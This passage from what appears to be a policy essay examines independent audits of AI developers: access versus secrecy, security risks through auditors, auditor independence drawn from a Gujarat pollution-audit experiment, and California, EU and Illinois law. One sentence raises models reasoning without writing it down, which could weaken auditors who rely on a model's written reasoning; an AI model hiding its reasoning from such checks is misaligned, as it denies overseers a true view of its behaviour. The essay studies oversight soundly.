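Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were very uncertain. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but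 they are also well placed to know what current audits miss.

### The case for secrecy

More access also creates risks for the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy and export laws can restrict what a developer shares. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, and that thieves have already stolen research from at least two leading AI companies.

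Attackers could also get in through auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had accidentally exposed to the internet. They failed, but METR considered it a near miss and increased its spending on security.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to withhold information from an auditor. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that even a competent and thorough developer can't give outsiders much reason to trust its claims about training, because the evidence is private. On this view, a developer with more to keep secret has a greater need for a trustworthy outsider to examine it.

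A developer can also reduce the risk by having auditors work in its offices on its monitored laptops, or by dividing sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it. Companies negotiating mergers already use "clean teams", whose members may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would matter. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side hide its material from the other during a test, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

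Some exclusions could still affect the findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR's team has access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but that staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The first two exclusions seem unlikely to matter much for most safety claims. The third could matter more, because an auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning may need to know how much the model can reason without writing anything down.

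### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to have their pollution measured by outside auditors that they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories.

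In the new arrangement, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

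The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. This matters for AI because removing the fee may not be enough. METR takes no fee, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs developers to invite it in, and a developer can choose a different evaluator next time. Faculty depends on Anthropic for both the invitation and the fee.

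The Gujarat arrangement would be difficult to copy. Very few organisations can evaluate a leading AI developer, so random assignment would mean choosing from a short list. Repeat measurements would also be harder to interpret, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas two teams can measure a chimney's emissions and get comparable numbers. Repeat measurements would work better for simpler facts, such as how many alerts staff reviewed within 48 hours.

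Brundage and colleagues think that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They want researchers to develop alternatives urgently, and their third level requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. A shared fund that all large developers had to pay into would be one way to do this, as long as they didn't control who received the money.

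### What the law would add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, helps with several of the tests. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives an auditor a dated commitment backed by penalties. They must also report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could compare the state's incident reports with a developer's public list, though the developer writes both.

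The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the protected recipients, so an engineer who confides in METR or Apollo may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general. The law doesn't require an independent audit either.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. An evaluator backed by these powers wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill, but the Commission has to decide to use them. So far, developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated access between themselves.

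Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, would require large developers to hire a reputable outside auditor every year to assess whether they had followed their own safety protocols. None of the four projects that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 covers such an assessment. Under the bill, however, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.
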